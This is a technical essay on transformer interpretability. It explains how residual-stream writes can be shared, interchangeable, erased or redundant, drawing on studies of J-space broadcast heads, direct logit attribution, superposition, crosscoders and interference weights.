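The most detailed evidence of wide uptake comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which mainly studied the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers looked for the direction in which a small push to the stream would do the most to make the model produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts and repeated the calculation at each layer they studied.

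These directions outnumber the stream's dimensions, so together they could describe almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" more narrowly, as the vectors made by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25. The J stands for Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives behind the calculation. The J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the stream's variance.

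To measure uptake by MLP layers, Gurnee and colleagues fed a single direction into the next MLP layer and compared the size of the output with the output for a random direction. In the middle layers, J-space directions produced outputs about ten times as large. Directions written by individual neurons in the preceding layer produced outputs no larger than random ones did. They acknowledge that this measure is rough, because in a real run the rest of the stream also affects how the MLP layer responds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports that far more components read from and write to J-space directions than ordinary ones, in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many.

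Gurnee and colleagues studied how this information moves between token positions by scoring each attention head on how strongly it passes on J-space directions and whether those directions remain distinguishable afterwards. They call the top 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers "broadcast heads". These differ from Wang's broadcasting heads, which are mostly in the first two layers and which Wang identified by counting how many later heads read what they write.

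Gurnee and colleagues then set the outputs of the broadcast heads to zero. At each position they listed the 25 tokens whose J-space directions were most active in the normal run, and checked how many stayed in the top 25. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent did, compared with 86 per cent when they instead zeroed the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

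The broadcast heads seem almost dispensable for next-token prediction, but not for reporting a concept added to the stream. Gurnee and colleagues added a concept's direction to the stream while the model read a prompt, then asked the model to name any thought it could detect. The normal model named the concept in 54 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads did not reduce the rate. In the next-token test, removing the broadcast heads left most of the J-space contents in place, so other heads, or computation at each position, must account for much of what the J-space holds.

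Changing one J-space direction can also alter several kinds of answer. The researchers asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction each time. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". Anthropic argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each type of question, the change would have affected at most one answer. This is good evidence that several computations use the same signal.

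In another swap of the same kind, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the stream must also have carried the language in some form outside the J-space. The computations that named the language used the J-space form and those that continued the text used the other, so the two forms were not interchangeable copies.

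The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors and that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, accept that the J-space's wide connections resemble this kind of broadcasting, but they have several reservations about the comparison.

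In the brain, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing rise in activity. The researchers think ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated in the J-space, though later tests with ambiguous inputs found sharp transitions. They also note that 25 active concepts is a lot compared with the three or four items human working memory usually holds. The count of 25 may be inflated, since several tokens can describe one idea, and further tests suggested that only about six unrelated items are present at once.

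Their other two reservations concern the structure of the network. The original theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so one can't remove it as a separate part. The brain's workspace also relies on loops that sustain its activity. Within a single pass, a transformer component can't send anything back to the components whose output it reads. Dehaene and Naccache point out that successive layers and repeatedly producing new tokens may partly make up for this. The evidence for wide uptake doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

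### What a unique channel would be

In a wired system, a channel is unique if no other wire joins the same two points. The closest equivalent in a transformer is a direction with only one effective writer or only one effective reader. A component is effective if what it writes or reads along that direction makes a noticeable difference for the inputs being studied.

Removing a direction's only effective writer has a different effect from removing its only effective reader. If a direction has one effective writer and many readers, removing the writer removes the signal for all of them. If it has several writers and one effective reader, removing one writer removes only part of the signal, while removing the reader leaves the signal unused.

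Uniqueness also depends on the reader. Suppose one head writes the vector (1, 0) and another writes (0.6, 0.8). A reader that responds only to (0, 1) receives 0.8 from the second head and nothing from the first, so the second head is its only writer. A reader that responds only to (1, 0) receives 1.6, the sum of 1 from the first head and 0.6 from the second, so the second head is one of its two writers even though its output hasn't changed.

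We can use weights to find candidates for a unique channel, but they aren't enough to confirm one. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues at first found that the induction heads read significantly from only one earlier head. They later discovered a software error, and the corrected calculation showed that two of the induction heads also read from a second head.

In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, the same previous-token head writes most strongly into the keys of all five induction heads, so a circuit diagram would show it as their main source of input. Yet freezing it reduces copying by only 1.9 per cent. Other heads may already write enough along the directions that the induction heads read, or a hidden backup may become active when this head is frozen. The coupling coefficient cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it describes the weights, which the ablation does not change.

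## When one component can stand in for another

Whether one write can make up for another, as may happen with the previous-token head in GPT-2 small, depends on the component that reads them. That component receives only their sum, with no record of which component wrote what, so it responds the same way to any two sums that agree along the directions it reads.

Suppose the stream $x$ includes a write $a$, and a researcher takes out $a$ and puts in another write, $b$. A reader with input matrix $R$ then receives $R(x - a + b)$ instead of $Rx$. Leaving out normalisation, the two are equal exactly when

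$$R\,a = R\,b.$$

The writes are then interchangeable for this reader, even if they differ greatly along directions that $R$ maps to zero. The components that produced them may work quite differently, as in degeneracy.

Whether the equation holds depends on the reader, the input, the token position and the order of the layers. An attention head counts as three readers, one each for queries, keys and values, so replacing one write with another may preserve what the head copies but change where it attends. Two heads that write the same vector on one prompt may write different vectors on the next. Both writes must be at the same token position, and the replacement must be written before the reader runs. In GPT-2 small, a head in the tenth layer could supply the unembedding with what a head in the third layer normally supplies, but it would run too late to do the same for the fifth layer's MLP.

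An attention score is also a sum, so parts of a single head can overlap in the same way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces. In one attention layer, a piece of the query matrix that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" matches two pieces of the key matrix. One key piece responds to "it". The other responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". Whether one key piece duplicates the other depends on the input. In a phrase like "it is", both add to the attention from "is" to "it". In "there is", only the "there" piece contributes. In a text containing "make it probable", only the "it" piece detected the "it".

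### Three writers and two readers

A component can still be needed even if another component's write would have the same effect on a particular reader. Suppose component A writes (2, 0) and component B writes (2, 3) to an otherwise empty stream, which then holds (4, 3). Reader r fires if the first number is at least 2, and reader s fires if the second number is at least 2. Removing either component leaves the first number at 2, so r still fires, but removing B leaves the second number at 0, so s stops firing.

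If we remove A, the stream becomes (2, 3) and both readers still fire. If we remove B, it becomes (2, 0), so r still fires but s doesn't. Reader r fires as long as either A or B is present, while s fires only if B is present. Whether B is redundant therefore depends on which reader we consider.

Now add a third component, C, which writes (−2, 0).

| Removed | Stream | Does r fire? | Does s fire? |
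|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 3) | Yes | Yes |
| A | (0, 3) | No | Yes |
| B | (0, 0) | No | No |
| C | (4, 3) | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | (2, 3) | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | (2, 0) | Yes | No |

With C in the model, removing A or B alone stops r from firing, but removing A and C together doesn't. Adding C has made A essential for r instead of spare, although neither A's write nor r has changed. A and B are still interchangeable for r because each supplies 2, but whether either one is spare depends on everything else in the sum.

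Before C was added, r could lose a write only because it has a threshold and its input exceeded that threshold. The unembedding has no threshold, so if it reads the first number, removing A lowers its input by 2, whatever else the stream contains. B would have to write more than it does in the normal run to make up for A, as some heads do after an ablation.

Normalisation complicates the example because it lets a write affect readers that don't read its direction. With only A and B in the stream, and no learned constants, removing A raises what s receives by nearly 40 per cent. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, normalisation makes each component affect almost every later one.

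Some neurons work mainly by changing how much normalisation shrinks the stream. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding barely responds to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer that write large vectors almost entirely within those dimensions. These writes make the stream larger, so normalisation divides it by more, which moves the logits closer together. The model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top choice. The researchers froze six such neurons at their average outputs and measured the effect on prediction error. When they also held the divisor fixed, only a small fraction of the effect remained for some of the neurons. So for one component to stand in for another in a model with normalisation, its write must also leave the stream nearly the same size.

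### Writes that cancel

Real components can also act like C. Elhage and colleagues expected components to compete for space in the stream, and reported hints that some perform "memory management" by reading a signal and writing its negative. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights. Some attention heads attend mostly to the current token and, along certain directions, write back the negative of what they read. Elhage and colleagues caution that these components may delete information only in some situations. A standard transformer has no separate operation for deleting information, but *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a design with a built-in step that erases whatever lies along a learned direction.

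In the example, C wrote (−2, 0) no matter what it read. Suppose instead that C reads A's write and produces its negative. In a normal run, the three writes are still (2, 0), (2, 3) and (−2, 0), and the stream still ends at (2, 3). But removing A now removes C's write too, so the stream stays at (2, 3) and r still fires. So r depends on A if C's write is fixed, but not if C erases A's write, and you can't tell which is the case from the writes in a single normal run. Even when r doesn't depend on A, a component that reads after A but before C may, because it receives A's write before C erases it.

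Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an early clear case of erasure in a four-layer language model. To track how much of a write $b$ remained in the stream $x$, they used the projection ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, b) = \frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer. After the third layer's heads had written, it was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 91 per cent of the first-layer head's output.

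The researchers then tested whether these six heads were responding to the write or adding something that happened to oppose it. They subtracted the first-layer head's output from the input to the six heads' values and left it in place everywhere else. The ratio now stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading the write. The six heads therefore resemble the C in the example that erases A, not the C with a fixed write. The second layer can read almost all of the first-layer head's output, but little of it reaches the third layer's MLP.

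### Direct logit attribution

Erasure causes problems for direct logit attribution, a common way of finding which components produced a prediction. The method credits a component with the amount its write $a$ adds to each token's logit. This amount is the direct effect defined earlier, with zero as the replacement and the sign reversed, so it equals $(a/\sigma)\,G\,W_U$.

The arithmetic is correct because the final stream is a sum that includes this write, but the result can be misleading. If a later head erases the write, the method assigns a large contribution to the writer and a large opposite contribution to the eraser, although together they may change almost nothing. For example, if a head adds 3 to the logit of "bottom" and an eraser subtracts 2.7, someone who looks only at the first head would conclude that it strongly promotes "bottom", even though the pair adds only 0.3.

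Janiak and colleagues compared the first-layer head's contribution with that of the erasing heads at every position in 30 texts, using the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely tokens. They counted only the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on the first-layer head. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of what the first-layer head appeared to add.

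Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts to expose the problem. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the first-layer head favoured "bottom" over "top". But its measured contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the prompt to work out the answer. The same test sharply changed the scores of four other high-scoring heads. The study shows that the method can mislead, but it covers only one head in one small model, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results by intervening on the model.

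Direct logit attribution can also be inaccurate without any erasure, because it holds the final normalisation's divisor fixed. Baroni and colleagues instead subtracted each head's output just before that normalisation and let the divisor change. In GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution differed from this measure by an average of 49 per cent of the typical effect. The discrepancy fell to zero after they briefly trained the model to work with constant divisors, which made its predictions only slightly worse.

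Direct effects can also be a poor guide to total effects in large models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Either erasure or self-repair would produce this pattern.

### Erasure in larger models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for erasure in Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the cosine of the angle between each layer's write and the stream it is added to. The value is negative when the layer writes against the stream's existing content and positive when it reinforces it. On ten maths problems, after an initial stretch, most layers in the first half of the network wrote against the stream. Around the middle, the layers switched sharply to reinforcing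 it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same switch at a similar relative depth in models of different sizes.

A study of individual neurons seems to show the opposite order. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the input and output weights of MLP neurons in 12 models. Neurons that add more of the direction they detect dominated the early and middle layers, while later layers tended more towards neurons that reduce it.

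These results can both be right because they measure different things. Csordás and colleagues compare a whole layer's output with the whole stream, while Gerstner and Schütze compare one neuron's output with the direction the neuron detects. A layer can reinforce the stream overall while many of its neurons remove small parts of it. Csordás and colleagues also note that their cosine doesn't capture new information that a layer writes while erasing something else. Both studies suggest that components often remove part of what they read, but neither identifies which component wrote the removed part. Identifying that component takes a test like the one on the four-layer model.

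Contributions to the final logits largely cancel. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. For a net contribution of 1, that means 8 in favour of the token and 7 against it. A single prediction appeared to depend on 3,000 to 200,000 neurons and attention channels when Oskin ignored the signs of their contributions, but only on dozens when he measured contributions relative to the net.

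The cancellation was even stronger at the inputs of neurons inside the model. About a dozen earlier components accounted for 90 per cent of a neuron's net input, compared with many thousands when Oskin ignored the signs of their contributions. How much two writes cancel therefore also depends on which component reads them.

However, cancellation alone isn't evidence that components are erasing each other's work. If 10,000 components each contributed 1 or −1 at random, with none erasing another's work, about 5,000 would still push each way and the net would typically be around 100 in either direction. Oskin interprets the opposing contributions mostly as a side effect of carrying and organising information in the stream, not as a rival circuit.

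### Leftover writes

If no component erases a write, it stays in the stream after the components that need it have read it. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, tested whether such leftovers still matter. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to put lists of numbers in order. The final stream at each position has only five terms:

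$$e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the writes of the two heads, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are those of the two MLP layers. Of 40 models, 17 needed both heads to sort, and the leftover tests used these 17.

The researchers deleted the first head's output, $a_1$, from the stream after the first MLP layer had read it. In every model, at least 98.5 per cent of the predictions stayed the same, and the average was 99.9 per cent. Yet when they removed the head entirely in their main experiments, no model could still sort. $a_1$ is essential to the first MLP layer but almost irrelevant to everything that reads the stream afterwards, because the MLP layer's output already contains the necessary information from $a_1$.

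Deleting $m_1$ just before the final normalisation, after the second head and the second MLP layer had read it, left an average of 97.6 per cent of predictions unchanged in 12 models, but only 2 to 47 per cent in the other five. In those five, the second layer's writes did not fully contain the information in $m_1$, so the unembedding still depended on it. Four of the five had learned to sort numbers from 1 to 1,024, the largest range tested, and the fifth had learned to sort numbers from 1 to 512.

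Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that in the 12 models, the unembedding needs only $e$, $a_2$ and $m_2$. Their tests don't quite establish this, because they deleted $a_1$ and $m_1$ only separately. As with A and B before C arrived, deleting both may be harmful even if deleting either one alone is harmless. The tests also checked only whether the model's top choice stayed the same, so they would not detect a change in its confidence.

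### Grouping readers

One could object that this definition is too fine-grained to use. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers, which form 12,090 pairs. It also has 445 readers: three for each head, one for each MLP layer, and the unembedding. A full account could require up to 5.4 million comparisons for a single token position in a single prompt.

Researchers can reduce this number by grouping readers that use the same subspace. Let $P$ be the projection onto a subspace, meaning the operation that keeps the part of a vector inside it and discards the rest. If a reader responds only to that part, then $R = RP$. Two writes with $Pa = Pb$ therefore satisfy

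$$Ra = RPa = RPb = Rb,$$

and they are interchangeable for every reader in the group, again leaving out normalisation. One comparison replaces many.

This approach suits the narrow channels that Merullo and colleagues found. The signal from the inhibition heads to the mover head occupies roughly one dimension, so a single number describes what each inhibition head contributes through that channel. Two inhibition heads are nearly interchangeable for the mover head's queries if their numbers are close.

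Other subspaces have less definite boundaries. When Wang ranked directions by how strongly all the heads use them, the scores fell smoothly with no natural cutoff, so the researcher has to choose how many directions to include in a shared subspace. Some heads that seem to do the same thing may not belong in one group. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, several heads in one layer attend to the previous token, but they tend to copy information from different subspaces.

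Grouping also reduces only the number of readers to check, not the number of prompts, and it can't show what else is in the sum. When C joined A and B, A became essential to r even though r still read the same direction. To detect such a change, a researcher has to run the model on the prompts of interest and remove components both individually and in combination.

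## Superposition and information spread over many components

Whether a model can make duplicate writes without crowding out other information depends on how much room its stream has. GPT-2 small has a combined total of 60 MLP neurons and attention head channels for each dimension of its stream. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding mostly use a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of them free. Still, width seems to be scarce. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) describes a design that enlarges the stream while keeping the model's size and the computation per example constant. Models with the larger stream used training data and computing power more efficiently.

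### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a passage being in French. Many researchers think that models represent each feature as a direction, and the feature's strength as a distance along it. A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a model uses these extra directions to store more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a component that reads another feature's direction picks up a weak false signal.

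Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ holds one learned constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three if the features were usually present, but stored all five if they were rare. When the features were equally important and each was present 5 per cent of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

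In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the others are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). Suppose every direction vector has length 1, every feature that is present has strength 1, and every constant in $b$ is −0.31.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 present: reading | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only 1 present: output | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
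| 1 and 3 present: reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 present: output | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the constant and the ReLU remove every false trace. They also weaken the true signal, but the network can offset this by using longer vectors. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the output misses both and shows feature 2, which is absent.

Superposition therefore works only if such collisions are rare. If each of the five features is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together on 2.3 per cent of inputs. If each is present half the time, that figure is 81 per cent.

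Elhage and colleagues also note that without the nonlinear filter, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. In a transformer, any of this filtering has to happen in the components that read the stream.

A wider stream makes each false trace smaller. In GPT-2 small, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036, which is small enough to have little effect on its own. But the traces add up, so if 100 features of strength 1 are active in random directions, their combined trace along any other direction is typically about 0.36.

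### The price of a second copy

To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_k (W_k\cdot \hat{W}_i)^2}.$$

Feature $i$ has the vector $W_i$, and $\hat{W}_i$ is that vector scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The denominator measures how much all the stored features, including this one, overlap with its direction. A feature scores 1 if no other feature overlaps with its direction. Two features that point in opposite directions score ½ each, and each feature in the pentagon scores ⅖. When the features are packed efficiently, the scores seem to add up to the number of dimensions.

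A duplicate in a new direction therefore takes space from other features. If a copy of feature 1 joined the pentagon and the six directions spread out evenly, each would get a third of a dimension. Neighbours would then be 60° apart, and the false trace between them would rise from 0.31 to 0.5. But the feature would survive if a later component erased one of its two directions. The value of this protection depends on the conditions the network is trained under. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons, learn to spread each feature over several units. A network that never loses a neuron in training benefits less from giving up space for this protection.

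A duplicate in the same direction needs no new space. If two components both write (1, 0) when the text is French, their outputs merge into one stronger signal, (2, 0). If one component fails, a reader still detects the feature only if half the usual signal exceeds its threshold. The stronger signal also interferes more with other features. In the pentagon, doubling feature 1 doubles its trace on feature 2 to 0.62, which is too much for a constant of −0.31 to remove.

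### Composition and superposition

Whether spreading a signal over many units protects it against the loss of some of them depends on the code. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates two ideas behind the word "distributed", composition and superposition, using examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 to compare codes in neuroscience. In these examples, neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes give 16 possible objects.

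Suppose a network represents 16 objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. A local code has one neuron for each object, so it needs 16. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs eight, and a green square turns on two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, one for each object. Olah describes the dense code as maximal superposition.

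If the local code loses a neuron, it loses one object. If the compositional code loses its "green" neuron, it no longer marks four objects as green, but it still represents their shapes. If the dense code loses a neuron, its 16 patterns collapse into eight, and each object becomes indistinguishable from one other. The dense code is the most fragile of the three, even though it spreads each object over all its neurons.

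Olah argues that composition and superposition trade off because both use the same activation patterns. If features can occur in any combination, all the patterns are in use, and $m$ neurons can represent only $m$ features. If only one item occurs at a time, the number of items they can represent grows exponentially with $m$, although retrieving them requires a nonlinear step. Language probably lies in between, because its features combine but only a few occur at once, which leaves patterns free for superposition.

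Protecting against the loss of a neuron would also use some of those patterns. Suppose the fourth neuron in the dense code turned on only when an odd number of the other three were on. A reader could then work out the state of any one missing neuron from the remaining three, but the code could represent only eight objects instead of 16.

### What spreads over what

In a transformer, "distributed" can also describe three different relations between features and components.

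One feature may depend on many neurons. If 100 neurons each write 0.01 along a direction, a component that reads that direction receives 1, and removing one neuron leaves 0.99. The feature tolerates small losses, although no other neuron makes up the missing share. If one neuron instead writes 0.6 and the other 99 write 0.4 between them, removing that one neuron leaves only 0.4. Spreading a feature over the 768 numbers of the stream does not protect it against the loss of a component. The stream has no privileged basis, so that spread depends only on the choice of axes, and Olah calls it a trivial sense of "distributed".

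One neuron may also serve many features, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. This makes a model less robust, because removing the neuron disturbs all of those features. The damage is easy to miss, however. If a neuron serves 20 independent features, each present in 1 per cent of inputs, then 82 per cent of inputs contain none of them. A researcher who tests only a few prompts may wrongly conclude that the neuron is redundant.

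Several layers may contribute to one feature, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Because the stream sums what layers write, two successive layers can work almost like parallel branches, except that the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. Suppose a component reading the stream needs at least 0.8 along some direction. If two layers each write 0.5, both are necessary. If each writes 1 independently, either is enough. If the later layer writes 1 only because it read the earlier layer's 1, the model can lose the later layer but not the earlier one. The signal builds up over two layers in all three cases, so the build-up alone doesn't show which layers the model can lose. Lindsey and colleagues also caution that a feature's gradual growth across layers could be joint production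 or amplification.

### Merging a feature across layers

To find features in superposition, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and approximates each stream vector as a sum of a few of them. If they train one dictionary per layer, the same feature can appear in many of the dictionaries, because what a layer writes stays in the stream.

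A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads many layers at once and gives each feature one strength but a separate direction for every layer. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical model in which two features persist through five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer would list 13 features in total, while an ideal crosscoder would list three.

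If a component writes "French" once, the signal appears in the dictionary of every later layer, and removing that write removes the signal from all of them. The ten extra entries are therefore not spare copies, and counting entries layer by layer exaggerates how many sources a feature has.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate autoencoders on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a substantially lower loss, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features. They conclude that the layers contain a lot of "redundant (linearly correlated) structure". At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss. Redundancy here means that much of what is in one layer's stream can be predicted from another's. The result doesn't show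 whether the model could lose any of that information.

Whether two layers contain the same feature also depends on how "the same" is defined. Lindsey and colleagues contrast their crosscoders with earlier work that required a feature to keep the same direction in every layer. A crosscoder only requires the feature to be active on the same inputs, so its direction can change between layers. Most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. The model therefore does more than pass the original write along. A component that reads the residual stream may respond to the later version of a feature but not the earlier one. The two versions are then not interchangeable for that component, even though they carry the same information and the crosscoder counts them as one feature.

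Even a merged feature may rely on fewer layers than it seems to. Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight layers of several models. They set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero at a time and measured how much each feature's strength changed. From the changes $S^{\ell}$ they calculated

$$c = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S^{\ell}},$$

which is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all of them. In Pythia-410M the average was about 2, although the sizes of the crosscoder's weights suggested more than 7. Demou and colleagues then tied the layers' weights together and blanked out random layers during training, so that features had to be recoverable when a layer was missing. This roughly doubled the average.

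The score measures how evenly a feature depends on the layers, not how much it weakens when one is removed. A feature that loses 10 per cent of its strength whichever layer is removed scores 8, and so does one that disappears completely each time. The experiment also removed layers only from the crosscoder's input, so it doesn't show which layers the transformer itself needs.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) merged features in a different way, by training cross-layer transcoders to imitate a model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. With cross-layer transcoders,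 the average path between input and output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Shorter paths are easier to understand, but the merged graph attributes to the first layer work that later layers may do. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the merged graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the merged graph is unfaithful to its mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known. Cross-layer transcoders can replace the circuit's successive steps with a sum of one-step circuits that has the same behaviour, and common penalties for using many features can encourage this. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

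If seven layers amplify "Copenhagen" in turn, a list of features by layer suggests seven copies, while a merged list suggests one source. Neither list shows what would happen if the fourth layer failed, which depends on how much that layer adds and which later layers read its output.

### Connections that nothing needs

Few directions in a crowded stream are exactly at right angles, so almost any two features have some virtual weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this weight can be large even if the two features are never active together. Such accidental connections are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting point and data. The weights the task required were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were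 unrelated to those in the other.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, no normalisation and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, kept the remaining error as a separate correction, and calculated the virtual weights that link tokens, positions, features and logits. This produced about 331 million weights, which cannot vary independently. For example, the 16.8 million weights from features to logits all come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million entries.

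In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one that increases "utions", which would give "ACETYLCHOLINUTIONS". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. It usually does little damage because other contributions outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Its helpfulness is the average rise in prediction error when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, this is

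$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the source and $p_j$ is the probability of the token. If $w$ is 2 and $s$ is 1, the effectiveness is 0.5 when the token has a probability of one half, but only 0.0002 when its probability is one in ten thousand. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN".

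Large weights are not always misleading. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on tokens common in Chinese, and these weights are helpful. But across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the error on new text. The original model's error was 3.38 nats. Removing 70 per cent of the weights added about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent added less than 0.1. Removing 99 per cent, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, badly damaged the predictions.

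### Redundant or merely noise

The surplus weights are in the expanded description of the model, so being able to prune them does not show that the model itself is 70 per cent redundant. Even after the heavier pruning, the remaining 15 per cent of weights number about 50 million, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

Turner and colleagues also note that removing a virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the model's original parameters. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the product of two vectors, one for each token. Changing the vector for "IN" would also change its connections to other logits, and changing the vector for "utions" would change what other tokens and features contribute to that logit. The unwanted connection is a by-product of storing useful ones in the same space, and it can't be removed separately.

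The weight from "IN" to "utions" isn't a spare either. Removing a spare does no harm because something else can do its work, but this weight has no useful work to take over. It fits well with Olah and colleagues' description of interference weights as real connections that are "essentially noise".

An ineffective weight is not always noise, because the effectiveness score is also low when a token's probability is close to 1. If ten weights all support the right answer and together raise its probability to 0.99, each may seem ineffective because the other nine keep the probability high without it. These weights would be redundant in the ordinary sense. To tell whether a weight is redundant or noise, a researcher has to remove the other supporting weights as well. A redundant weight would then become important, while noise would still contribute nothing useful.

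The pruning result limits how much of this kind of redundancy can exist among the discarded weights. Turner and colleagues removed 70 per cent of the weights together, so if those weights had been backups for one another in any important function, the error should have risen by more than 0.01 nats. The removed weights could still duplicate weights in the remaining 30 per cent.

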